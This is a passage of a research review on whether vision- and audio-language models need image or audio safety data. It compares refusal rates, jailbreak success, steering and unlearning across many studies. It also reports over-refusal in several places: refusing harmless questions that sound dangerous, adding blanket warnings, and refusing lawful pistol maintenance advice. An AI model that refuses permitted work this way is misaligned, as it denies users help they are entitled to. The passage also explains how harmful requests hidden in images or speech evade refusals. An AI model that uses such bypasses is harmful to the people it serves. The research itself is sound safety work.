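OpenAI knew the right response in advance with this method because it already had the typed original. It also trained the model on requests for judgments about people that a photograph can't support, which the card calls ungrounded inferences. These requests came from red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and people reviewed them before training. OpenAI wanted the model to answer them with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that."

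After this training, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice and 100% of requests for ungrounded inferences. OpenAI also wanted refusals to be concise. The share that met this standard rose from 44.4% to 72.2% for illicit advice and from 7.5% to 50% for ungrounded inferences.

The card does not isolate the effect of the added data. OpenAI credits its progress on refusals to that data combined with ongoing safety work and safeguards outside the model. One safeguard was software that read any text in an image and passed it to a moderation classifier. GPT-4V reached the company's target of refusing 100% of harmful requests shown as screenshots, but only with training and outside safeguards combined.

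OpenAI also built some of the tests the same way as the training data, by replacing words with pictures, so good results on them may not extend to other formats.

A perfect refusal rate also doesn't show that the model could tell a bad question about a person from a reasonable one. Blind and low-vision people who tested Be My AI, an app that used GPT-4V, repeatedly asked what they and the people they met looked like. OpenAI called its refusal of ungrounded inferences a conservative approach and was still designing a way for the app to describe faces without naming anyone.

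### What adding vision does to refusals

Open models allow cleaner experiments, because researchers can train the same model in several ways. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked whether models stop refusing harmful requests because the data used to train them on images contain harmful material. They used the public data for LLaVA to train Llama 2 Chat 7B, a language model that had already been through RLHF, to accept images. Before training, they removed every example whose text a guard model (a separate safety classifier) flagged as unsafe, or whose image a detector flagged as explicit.

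The attack success rate on typed requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, and on requests with images it was 96.2%. The model's general language ability hardly changed. Some of the caution it lost was excessive. Llama 2 Chat had refused 68% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), while the version with vision refused 19.6%.

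Lee and colleagues suspected damage to layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had identified as responsible for recognising and refusing harmful requests. They gave both versions the same harmful typed questions and compared their internal states by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was close to 1 in the first layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and about 0.2 in the deepest layers.

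The deepest layers changed most, so this comparison alone can't show that layers 6 to 14 are responsible. A second experiment gives better evidence. Freezing those layers during vision training lowered the average attack success rate across typed and image tests from 75.3% to 66.4%, and freezing the later layers didn't work as well. Most of the improvement was on typed requests, so the frozen layers apparently held refusals that text could trigger but images mostly could not.

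Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied that second failure in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*. They collected 20,531 images of things such as guns, knives, alcohol and blood, and had a model write a caption for each. They gave three open vision-language models either the image or the caption, with an instruction to describe its harmful content. Qwen-VL-Chat refused 88.7% of the knife captions but only 5.4% of the knife images. No model refused more than 5.7% of the images in any category.

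Describing a photograph of a knife or a glass of wine is rarely harmful, so many of the responses counted as failures are what a user would want. The experiment is better evidence about whether refusal carries over from text to images than about how dangerous the responses are, because the same content often led to a refusal in words but almost never in a picture.

The two papers report different results for typed requests. All three models that Xu and colleagues tested refused captions about as often as the language models they were built on. Lee and colleagues found that refusals of typed requests fell sharply, and they call such losses inevitable. Their tests included disguised typed requests, which may have revealed damage that plain captions did not. GPT-4V also continued to refuse typed requests, but it had further safety training, so a developer can at least prevent or repair the loss.

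To explain the failure with images, Xu and colleagues first looked for the layer where a refusal begins. They converted the internal state after each layer j into probabilities for the next word, as if the model stopped there, and measured how much each word w had gained:

D_j(w) = log[P_j(w) / P_{j−1}(w)]

Suppose that in one layer the probability of "sorry" rises from 0.001 to 0.02, while that of "the" rises from 0.10 to 0.12. "Sorry" has a D of 3.0 and "the" has a D of 0.18, so "sorry" has gained far more by this measure, though it is still less likely. The refusal begins at the first layer where a word like "sorry" has a higher D than any other word.

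In those layers, the models paid the most attention to the harmful words in a caption. Hiding the words there disrupted refusals more than hiding them in other layers. An image's internal states in the same layers were not very similar to its caption's. Xu and colleagues then added the average of the caption's states, T, to the state of each image token, I_k:

I′_k = I_k + mean(T)

Adding states that carry the caption's content made the models refuse more images, especially when the researchers added them in the layers where refusals begin. This is a little like typing the caption next to the picture, but it shows that the refusal layers work when an image is present, provided that they receive input in a form they respond to.

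Lee and colleagues describe damage to the layers that produce refusals, while Xu and colleagues describe intact layers that receive unfamiliar input. Both could happen in the same model. But if Xu and colleagues are right, protecting the language model during vision training won't be enough, because pictures would still not trigger its refusals.

### Comparing typed and image training data

Lee and colleagues also tested the remedy. They switched from Llama 2 Chat, whose earlier RLHF would have made the results harder to interpret, to Tulu 2 7B, which has the same architecture but had only supervised training. They taught it to accept images, then trained one copy with DPO on text preference pairs and another on SPA-VL, Zhang and colleagues' image dataset. The first two columns of results are attack success rates.

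| Safety training | Typed requests | Requests with images | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% |
| Typed pairs | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% |
| SPA-VL pairs | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% |

Training on typed pairs cut the success of typed attacks by more than a third but barely affected attacks with images. SPA-VL, which includes images, worked better against both, so its advantage on image attacks may not come from the images. It may have been a more effective dataset overall, or it may have taught the model to refuse more of everything, as the rise in over-refusal suggests.

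Pan and colleagues ran a comparison that is easier to interpret. They trained MiniCPM-o 2.6, an open omni-modal model, on several datasets, including SPA-VL and VLGuard. Zong and colleagues released VLGuard, a set of image and text examples for supervised safety training, in 2024. Pan and colleagues also tested ECSO, a method that needs no training. ECSO checks the model's answer for harm and, if it finds any, replaces the image or sound with a caption and asks for a safer answer. The table gives attack success rates among requests that the model understood.

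| Method | Typed request | Key phrase written in an image | Key phrase spoken | Key phrase both written in an image and spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
| ECSO | 15.6% | 33.5% | 35.7% | 34.2% |
| DPO on typed pairs (HH-Harmless) | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% |
| DPO on SPA-VL | 5.7% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 20.1% |
| Supervised training on VLGuard | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% |

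The models trained on the typed pairs and on SPA-VL with the same algorithm did equally well on typed requests, but the one trained on typed pairs was more than twice as likely to give a harmful answer when the phrase was in an image. A difference in overall dataset quality doesn't easily explain this gap. The typed pairs still helped with images, far more than typed data did in Lee and colleagues' experiment. A second typed dataset helped less, leaving the rate of harmful answers for images at 50.4%, so the choice of dataset matters as well as the modality.

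Pan and colleagues then tried training closer to the kind the out-of-distribution argument supports. They converted the typed pairs and VLGuard into four formats: text alone, text with an image, text with audio, and all three together. They trained a separate copy of the model on each version and tested it on the matching format. These copies did only slightly better than copies trained on the original datasets, and the gains were smallest for all three together.

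This counts against the argument, because changing the format of the training data should have helped a lot if format were the main problem. The large advantage of SPA-VL and VLGuard over typed pairs may come partly from what their examples contain. This experiment is also the only one here that used audio in training, because Pan and colleagues could find only typed safety datasets and ones with images. There is therefore much less evidence for training on harmful recordings than for training on images.

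The timing of safety training may also matter. Lee and colleagues mixed VLGuard into the vision training of Llama 2 Chat, which cut the success rate of attacks with images from 96.2% to 3.1%. Typed attacks succeeded 44.8% of the time, so mixing in image examples from the start evidently didn't stop the model from losing refusals of typed requests. Training on VLGuard after the vision training lowered both rates to 0.7%, but the model then refused 73.2% of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

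### The gap in newer models

These experiments all used small open models, and large commercial models have had much more safety training. Pan and colleagues tested some of each on Omni-SafetyBench, which presents every request in 24 forms. These forms cover nine input types: text, image, video or audio alone; text with an image, a video or audio; and text and audio with either an image or a video.

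The format that models handled worst varied. When the benchmark split a request between text and one other modality, three of the ten models did worst with images, three with video and four with audio. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the four that did worst with audio, had its highest attack success rate, 13.9%, when the key phrase was spoken and followed by noise. MiniCPM-o 2.6 reached 78.6% when the image contained both a picture and the written phrase. A developer who trains only on images could miss the format that a particular model handles worst.

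To measure how even a model's safety is, Pan and colleagues first score each format:

S = (1 − A) · (1 + 0.5 · R) / 1.5

Here A is the attack success rate and R the refusal rate, both counted only where the model understood the request. Consistency is e^(−5σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores across all 24 forms, so it is 1 when every score is the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro's consistency was 0.83 (σ of about 0.04), and MiniCPM-o 2.6's was 0.42 (σ of about 0.17). However, Unified-IO 2, an older open model, had a consistency of 0.81 because it was unsafe in nearly every format, with an average score of 0.28. A small gap between text and images is therefore a good sign only if the model handles text well.

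*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) measures how often more recent models respond safely to ordinary test questions and to attacks meant to get around safeguards.

| Model | Text, ordinary tests | Images, ordinary tests | Text, attacks | Images, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 92.1% | 54.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 82.5% | 41.2% | 75.4% |
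| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 83.3% | 33.4% | 78.9% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 72.0% | 31.4% | 58.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 68.0% | 46.4% | 68.3% |

On ordinary tests, only Gemini 3 Pro and Doubao 1.8 did worse with images than with text. Under attack, all five models did better with images, the opposite of what the argument for image training predicts. But the text and image tests contain different requests, so the columns don't measure the gap between text and images the way Omni-SafetyBench does. The average for ordinary text tests also includes a quiz about social bias on which Qwen3-VL scored 45%. Without that quiz, Qwen3-VL's text average would be 89.0%, and it too would look worse with images.

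The attacks differ even more. The text attacks included programs that rewrite a request over several turns in response to the model's answers. For the image attacks, Ma and colleagues used fixed sets of examples from earlier work, because making new adversarial images for each model takes too long and gives unstable results. The image scores may therefore be higher because the attacks were weaker. Even so, GPT-5.2's score of 97.2% shows that a model can resist a large collection of published image attacks.

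Surprisingly, all five models gave safe answers at least 87% of the time on a test of harm by combination. They did much worse on memes, with scores from 55% to 89%. Ma and colleagues may have inflated the first result by using Qwen3Guard as the judge. It classifies text, and "Yes, half of each works well" looks harmless without the picture of the bottles. In the traffic-light experiment, where the correct verdict was fixed in advance, models judged many dangerous scenes safe.

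Google DeepMind publishes separate safety scores for text and images, but only as changes from an earlier model. The figures in the table come from its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) and its cards for *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*, *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). Negative numbers are improvements.

| Model, 2026 | Compared with | Change for text | Change for images |
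|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February | Gemini 3 Pro | +0.10 | −0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, March | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.18 | −21.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May | Gemini 3 Flash | −3.9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, August | Gemini 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, September | Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | 0 |

The most informative figure is the fall of 21.7 in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate of unsafe answers to image tests. If this is in percentage points, as in Google's other model cards, the older model must have answered at least 21.7% of the tests unsafely, since a rate can't fall below zero. The text score changed by little more than one point between the same two models, so image safety can improve a lot while text safety stays almost the same. The scores don't show whether training on harmful images caused the improvement.

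The zeros for the later Flash models are harder to interpret, because image safety may have been nearly perfect already or may have stopped improving. Google DeepMind lists audio and video among the inputs that Gemini 3.8 Flash accepts, but its table of automated safety results has no row for either.

### Whether a gap calls for this remedy

Where a model's refusals are weaker for images than for text, a developer may be able to strengthen them without training on image attacks. Xu and colleagues used a method that involves no safety training on images. While training a model to process images, they generated a caption for each one and added a loss that pulls the model's internal states for the image toward those for the caption at every layer. If the states match, refusals learned from text should also apply to images.

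Their model refused 29.4% of the knife images, compared with 1.2% for LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same language model. Across the seven categories, its refusal rate for images was 53% to 77% of the underlying language model's refusal rate for captions. Some of the gain may come from a related text that the system retrieves and supplies with each image, since 5,000 of the 1.16 million texts it searches are harmful. Even without that text, the model was safer than an ordinary one. It also maintained its performance on general vision tasks.

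This method can transfer only the refusals that the language model already makes. That model refused just 45.9% of knife captions, so even perfect transfer would have left most knife images without a refusal. A developer whose language model refuses more readily would benefit more from the method.

Lee and colleagues propose averaging the parameters of two models:

θ = 0.4 · θ_safe + 0.6 · θ_chat

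One model had safety training on VLGuard, and another had extra training on ordinary conversations about images. The combined model had an average attack success rate of about 0.5%. It scored 61.7% on general image tests, compared with 42.3% for the VLGuard model alone. Combining the models reduces the loss in general image performance caused by image safety training, but it still requires that training.

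Filters are another option, but software that reads writing in pictures, like OpenAI's, can't help when a photograph contains no words. ECSO covers more kinds of input, and for MiniCPM-o 2.6 it nearly halved the success rate of requests with a phrase written in an image. Training on the image datasets VLGuard or SPA-VL cut that rate by three quarters or more. Image data did better in this direct comparison, but only one small model was tested, and training on converted typed data added little.

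The alternatives are weakest for harms that have no text version. If a language model has never learned to refuse questions about a stranger's personality, matching photographs to their captions can't teach it to refuse. The developer has to write a rule or collect examples, as OpenAI did for GPT-4V. Each example can be an ordinary photograph with a direct question, without any disguise.

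## The case that text training is enough

A user can type most harmful requests, and developers already have large collections of typed examples to train on. The argument for relying on those examples is that the same language model writes the answer whether the request arrives as text, an image or audio. If the model has learned to refuse typed requests for help with fraud, it should also refuse spoken or photographed ones because they mean the same thing.

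Mixed training examples are also unlikely to cover every attack format, according to *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024), so users will keep finding formats that the training missed. A model that takes text, images, audio and video can receive 15 combinations of them, and each allows many attack formats. Because every request still passes through the language model, the paper proposes training only that part, using only text, so that it avoids writing harmful answers whatever the input.

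Xu and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of this view, since their models refused captions of knives but described the pictures. Supporters of text training can reply that the models may have needed a different kind of text training, or that they may already detect the harm in a picture and need only a small correction to refuse.

### Textual unlearning

Chakraborty and colleagues tested a different kind of text training, which they call textual unlearning. It adds to supervised training a step that lowers the probability of bad replies, by training on harmful answers with the sign of the loss reversed:

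L = −0.5 · L_harm + L_refuse + L_same

L_harm is the supervised loss on a harmful answer, and it has a minus sign, so training makes that answer less probable. L_refuse is the supervised loss on a reply such as "I cannot assist with this". L_same is a KL term like the one in RLHF, measured on ordinary questions.

They expect this to work across modalities because unlearning lowers the probability of harmful tokens throughout an answer. Each harmful token makes the next one more likely, and supervised training gives little protection once a harmful answer has begun, because it mostly teaches the model how to start a refusal. In one of their examples, a model trained with unlearning began a sentence as if to comply and ended it with a refusal.

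Chakraborty and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 on harmful typed questions and answers, with the encoder and projector frozen. For comparison, they used unlearning on FigStep, a small set of harmful requests written inside images, and supervised training on JailbreakV, a larger set of image attacks from eight sources. The table shows how often a guard model rated LLaVA-1.5's answers unsafe. Jailbreak in Pieces pairs pictures of dangerous objects with typed questions about "the objects in the image". miniJailbreakV is a part of JailbreakV kept out of training.

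| Training | Typed requests | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailbreakV | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 75.7% | 37.5% | – |
| Unlearning on text | 6.0% | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.2 hours |
| Unlearning on FigStep | 11.1% | 28.5% | 21.0% | 14.7 hours |
| Supervised training on JailbreakV | 9.8% | 7.9% | 6.8% | 14.3 hours |

Unlearning on text did best in every column, and results on LLaVA-1.6 were similar. Three volunteers also rated answers without knowing which model had written them. By their ratings, unlearning on text cut the success rate of Jailbreak in Pieces attacks from 92.0% to 7.7%.

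However, the comparison between text and images is uneven. The text data covered many kinds of harm, while FigStep has only one attack format and few examples. Supervised training on the more varied JailbreakV came close to text training against Jailbreak in Pieces by the guard model's count, though Chakraborty and colleagues consider supervised training the weaker method. The volunteers found a wider gap, 19.2% against 7.7%. Nobody ran unlearning on JailbreakV, so the experiment can't show whether images add anything when both datasets are varied. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the range of harms in the data matters much more than whether the data include images. Their results support that conclusion better than the claim that images have no benefit.

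Training with images took more than six times as long as training with text, but both runs finished within a day on a single GPU, so the difference in computing time is also less important than it looks. The larger advantage of text training is that nobody has to collect and check harmful images, which is work the training times don't include.

Unlearning barely changed LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on ordinary questions about images, from 68.2% to 68.5%, but a reward model's average score for its typed answers fell from 0.49 to 0.31. Chakraborty and colleagues did not measure over-refusal on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A model that had learned to refuse every request to explain how to make the object in a picture, even a harmless object such as a paper boat, could still have done well on their tests.

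### Benchmarks that state the harm in words

Suppose a test shows a photo of a bottle of bleach and a bottle of ammonia and asks, "Can I mix this bleach with this ammonia?" The text names both chemicals, so a model with good text training can refuse without using the picture. If the question is "Can I mix these?", the model has to read the labels. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that most image safety benchmarks are like the first question, which makes text training look better than it is.

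They call this visual safety information leakage. An unsafe pair leaks if a safety judge J reaches the same verdict without the image:

J(text, image) = J(text) = unsafe

Hu and colleagues applied this test to four benchmarks, using a guard model that accepts images. The model flagged 65.4% of the JailbreakV pairs as unsafe, nearly all of them (65.0% of the total) from the text alone. The difference was also below one percentage point on the other three benchmarks.

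A judge that mostly ignored images would give the same result, and this judge flagged only 30.9% of the pairs in one benchmark of harmful requests. The measurement may therefore overstate the leakage, and training results are better evidence.

Hu and colleagues built VLSBench, a set of about 2,400 images paired with neutral questions. They used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful questions without the words that revealed the harm, then paired the new questions with generated or existing images. They then trained models on text examples or on a similar number of image examples from VLGuard. The table gives the share of safe answers for these models and for one trained with DPO on 30,000 image preference pairs from SPA-VL.

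| Model | Safety training | JailbreakV | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 51.1% | 6.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Typed examples | 95.8% | 14.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLGuard | 81.9% | 21.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | SPA-VL | 97.1% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 87.5% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Typed examples | 98.9% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | VLGuard | 99.8% | 78.4% |

On JailbreakV, training on text examples worked about as well as training on image examples, or better. On VLSBench, where the text doesn't give away the harmful content in the image, text training scored lower than training on VLGuard, by 7 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11 for Qwen2-VL. Hu and colleagues also tested textual unlearning on LLaVA-1.5, which scored only 11.7% on VLSBench.

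Hu and colleagues conclude that requests without leakage call for image training, but their figures for Qwen2-VL are fairly encouraging for text training. Training on typed examples raised the model's score by 54 points, about five-sixths of the 65-point gain from training on VLGuard. For LLaVA-1.5, the gain from VLGuard was much smaller, and text training achieved only half of it. Perhaps a stronger model is better at applying to pictures what it learned from text, though two models are too few to tell.

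VLSBench has its own problems. It counts an answer with a warning as safe, and such answers made up 55.7 of the 67.4 points that Qwen2-VL scored after text training. All its image-text pairs are supposed to be harmful, so a model that added warnings to everything would score well. Some of its labels are also debatable. In one example, a picture shows children in a jail cell and the user asks for an engaging play scenario. The model suggests that the children pretend to be inmates, and the benchmark counts this as unsafe.

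Still, newer models show the same dependence on typed words. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) tested five recent open models on harmful images with two kinds of typed instruction. The models refused between 76.6% and 96.5% of the time when the instruction was openly harmful, but between 16.7% and 65.3% of the time when a neutral instruction only referred to the activity in the image. The refusal rate for Molmo2, a 2026 model, fell from 89.4% to 17.2%.

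Leakage doesn't explain all of the earlier success. In Jailbreak in Pieces, the typed text doesn't name the dangerous objects, yet unlearning on text cut the rate of unsafe answers by nine-tenths. Its questions openly ask for instructions, and the objects are plainly visible. VLSBench's questions ask for things like "tips" on a subject that is harmful only because of the picture. These requests may be harder for a model to connect with the refusals it learned from text.

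### Refusal directions taken from text

The other argument for text training is that models already recognise harm in pictures but fail to act on it. Researchers have tested this with refusal directions, which are directions in a model's internal activations that make refusal more likely when strengthened.

D'Incà and colleagues found these directions using text alone. They gave each model 100 harmful and 100 harmless typed requests and recorded its internal state at the last token of each request. They kept the harmful requests that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered, and subtracted one average from the other in every layer:

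d = (mean state for refused requests) − (mean state for answered requests)

Dividing d by its length gives the unit vector d̂. For a new input with state h, the dot product h · d̂ measures how far h extends in the refusal direction. Adding a positive multiple of d̂ to h makes a refusal more likely.

They then asked three models to caption safe and unsafe images while amplifying the component of h along d̂. In most layers, this made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones, so a direction learned from typed requests did respond to harm in pictures. But it also made the models refuse many safe images, because image states tended to point toward refusal whatever the image showed. At one layer of Google's Gemma 3, the model refused 96.4% of the safe images.

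Their method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), corrects for this by re-centring. They showed each model 128 plain images in random colours, averaged the states to get n, and subtracted n from the state of every new image. The coloured images have no harmful content, so n represents what images have in common.

Suppose states had only two numbers, with d̂ = (1, 0) and n = (6, 2). A photograph of a kitten gives the state (5, 3) and a photograph of a robbery gives (8, 3). The first number is large for both, so steering would push both toward refusal. After re-centring, the kitten is at (−1, 1) and the robbery is at (2, 1), so only the robbery points toward refusal.

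MARS leaves the kitten alone and moves the robbery:

h′ = h + r · d̂ if (h − n) · d̂ > 0, and h′ = h otherwise

Here r is the distance from the re-centred state to the nearer of the two text averages. If the average is (4, 1) for refused requests and (−3, 1) for answered ones, r is 2 and the robbery's state moves to (4, 1), the average for refusals. Real states have thousands of numbers and rarely land exactly on an average. Tying the step to this distance is meant to keep the state in a region where the model still works normally. But a state that points only slightly toward refusal can get as big a push as one that points there strongly, which may cause some over-refusal.

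The best layer differs between models, and D'Incà and colleagues choose it without using any harmful images. They look for a layer where a second set of typed requests gives nearly the same direction, where the two averages sort new typed requests correctly, and where harmless requests lie far from the boundary. They steer only while the model generates the first token of its answer, because that token largely determines whether the model refuses.

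The table shows results before and after steering. Each video request pairs an unsafe video with a harmless-sounding question. MMMU is a set of university-level questions about images.

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | Unsafe video requests refused | MMMU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | Not reported | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 28.8% → 69.2% | 50.1 → 50.1 |
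| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 4.7% → 11.9% | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 28.8% → 88.2% | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 26.2% → 78.2% | 50.8 → 38.2 |

Before steering, all five models captioned more than three-quarters of the unsafe images. Captioning an unsafe image is often acceptable, but the neutral-instruction test above shows the same weakness on requests for help, so the models' existing training was not enough. After steering, every model refused more, which suggests that the models already had much of the information needed to recognise the harm. The results are stronger evidence for using text to find and strengthen refusals than for leaving a text-trained model as it is.

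Re-centring was essential, since Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images without it. Even with it, InternVL 3.5 refused one safe image in ten. Qwen3.5 refused hardly any safe images but lost a quarter of its MMMU score, which D'Incà and colleagues attribute to modest over-refusal. Testing the steered model only on captions of safe photographs would have missed this drop.

They also compared MARS with SASA, a 2025 method that trains a classifier on a model's internal states using image safety data. InternVL 3.5 refused 76.9% of unsafe video requests with SASA and 11.9% with MARS. Qwen3-VL refused more with MARS (88.2%) than with SASA (40.3%). With SASA, Gemma 3 also refused 71.1% of safe images. Image data helped in some cases but didn't give consistently better results.

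MARS depends on the language model having a usable refusal direction, though apparently not a strong one. LLaVA-1.5 refused only 33 of the 100 harmful typed requests, but a direction taken from those 33 still raised its refusals of unsafe images by 28 points. MARS also relies on subtracting one average to remove the effect of the modality, which may not work in some models. D'Incà and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and they did not test audio.

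### Requests whose text is harmless

The unsafe images in the captioning test were mostly harmful in themselves. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied harder cases, where harmless text becomes harmful because of the image, including harm by combination. In a pilot test, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the text stated the danger and to 53.3% when only the image showed it.

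They read 200 of the model's failures. In 37% of them, the model ignored the dangerous detail. In the other 63%, it responded to the detail but didn't treat it as a risk, much like the models in the traffic-light experiment. For example, it correctly identified a pistol that the user had called a "mechanical item", then gave advice on swapping its parts.

Xiao and colleagues also start from a difference of averages, but they compare different groups:

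v = (mean state for openly harmful text) − (mean state for mixed requests that the model failed to refuse)

Adding v in the layers where the model forms a refusal made it more likely to refuse almost any request. A few layers earlier, at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL, adding v affected dangerous mixed requests much more than harmless ones. The researchers took v from that layer and refined it by training while keeping the model frozen. The training preserved v's effect on 300 harmful pairs from VLSBench and reduced its effect on 217 harmless questions.

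The method, safety-awareness representation transfer (SRT), therefore needs some image data, though far less than SPA-VL contains. On SIUO, a test of harm by combination, SRT cut Qwen3-VL's rate of unsafe answers from 46.7% to 19.8% and Gemma 3 12B's from 68.9% to 23.4%. On VLSBench, Qwen3-VL's rate fell from 34.1% to 1.5%. VLSBench also supplied the training pairs, but when Xiao and colleagues trained on SIUO instead, the rate on VLSBench was still 3.2%.

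Requests that pair harmful images with harmless text remained difficult. On a part of the HoliSafe benchmark made up of such requests, Qwen3-VL's attack success rate fell from 92.5% but was still 64.5%. The test checks only for refusal phrases, so it counts a helpful warning as a successful attack.

SRT had little effect on ordinary questions. Qwen3-VL's score on the general test MM-Vet rose from 64.4 to 65.0, but this is weak evidence because all 217 of the test's questions were used as the harmless examples in training. On two other general tests, its score stayed the same or fell by about one percent. The share of its SIUO answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the model wasn't just refusing more.

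Xiao and colleagues did not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and one of their examples suggests that over-refusal could be a problem. With SRT, the model refused to give any advice on replacing a pistol's parts, even for maintenance. The researchers present this refusal as a success, but many lawful gun owners would ask the same question.

### Spoken requests

Text training should carry over best to speech, since a spoken request can contain the same words as a typed one. OpenAI reported strong evidence of this in August 2024 from tests of GPT-4o, which processes text, images and audio in a single network and so can respond to speech without first converting it to text. To test the model's refusals, OpenAI turned its typed safety tests into speech with a voice generator and checked transcripts of the spoken answers.

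The *GPT-4o System Card* reports that 95% of GPT-4o's answers were safe for text and 93% for audio. The model complied with 81% of harmless typed requests and 82% of harmless spoken ones, which rules out the possibility that it was safe with audio only because it refused more. OpenAI concluded that its training to reduce harmful text output had carried over to audio.

The card doesn't show that text training alone produced this result. OpenAI also used audio in GPT-4o's later training and did not report in the card whether that audio included harmful requests. The tests also used clean synthetic speech, and OpenAI saw anecdotal signs that refusals weakened with background noise, echoes, poor recordings or interruptions. As a further safeguard, OpenAI ran a text moderation model on transcripts of both sides of the conversation and blocked harmful content.

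Smaller open models were less consistent. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal and Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio on 1,400 harmful requests, both typed and read aloud in one synthetic voice. It scored only answers that showed the model had understood the request. On its measure of how much safety worsens from text to speech, Phi-4 scored 22% and Qwen2-Audio 31%.

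Phi-4 gave more toxic answers, meaning ones with more abusive language, to spoken requests, while Qwen2-Audio gave more toxic answers to typed ones, though both differences were small. The inconsistency scores are also rough, because the automated judge agreed with a human researcher on only 68% of the safety labels in a check of 50 safety examples. Still, a developer can't assume that GPT-4o's two-point gap applies to another model, or even that speech is always less safe than text. *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that closeness between modalities can let attacks transfer between them as well as refusals.

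Sometimes a developer doesn't want the text rule to carry over. OpenAI decided to restrict erotic and violent speech because it may be more evocative or harmful than the same content in writing. It enforced this restriction with the moderation model, which blocks a spoken request if the transcript contains erotic or violent language.

Other rules concern the voice itself, and OpenAI had to train GPT-4o to follow them. It had similarly trained GPT-4V on questions about people in photographs. GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about a speaker's intelligence, accent and other traits rose from 60% in an early version to 84% in the released one. Its rate of correct refusals when users asked it to identify someone by voice rose from 83% to 98%.

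GPT-4o also had to learn which similar questions were harmless. If an unknown person says "four score and seven years ago" and the user asks who is speaking, OpenAI wants the model to recognise the quotation and answer "Abraham Lincoln". If a celebrity says an ordinary sentence, the model should refuse to name them. The released model answered 83% of the first kind of question correctly, up from 70%.

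## The case for contrasting and harmless examples over more attacks

If OpenAI had trained GPT-4o only on voices it should refuse to identify, the model could have got every training example right by refusing whenever anyone asked "Who is speaking?", even about the Lincoln quotation. People who favour contrasting examples think a lot of safety data has this flaw, so they would rather add harmless requests that share an attack's wording, picture or sound than add more attacks. When nearly every training example with some feature calls for a refusal, a model can learn to refuse because of the feature rather than the harm, and more attacks with the same feature reinforce this.

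This problem predates safety training. Models that answer questions about images could often guess the answer from the wording alone, according to *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026). Researchers had to balance the data with complementary pairs to make the models use the image.

### Shortcuts in safety data

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 questions about pictures, half of them harmful, and counts how many questions start with each word. The numbers in the table are invented.

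| Opening word | Harmful questions, refused | Harmless questions, answered | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | 20 | 410 | 5% |
| Word B | 200 | 0 | 100% |
| Any other word | 280 | 90 | 76% |

A model that refused every question not opening with word A would be right 890 times out of 1,000, without using the picture or anything after the first word. The correlation between the word and the label is spurious because the word has nothing to do with the harm. If word A opened equal numbers of harmful and harmless questions, the model couldn't use it to predict the label. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes how text models learn such shortcuts. The model quickly learns to rely on keywords and formatting, the loss falls early, and further training does little to teach it what makes a request harmful.

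In *Safety Mirage* (2025), Chen, Yao and colleagues found this pattern in VLGuard. One word opened more than 80% of the harmless questions, and another appeared only in harmful ones. A copy of LLaVA-1.5 fine-tuned on VLGuard gave harmful answers to 0.2% of the harmful questions. When they reworded each question to open with the "harmless" word, the rate rose to 25%. Paraphrases without that word had little effect. Rewording harmless questions to open with the "harmful" word raised refusals from 4.5% to 91.8%.

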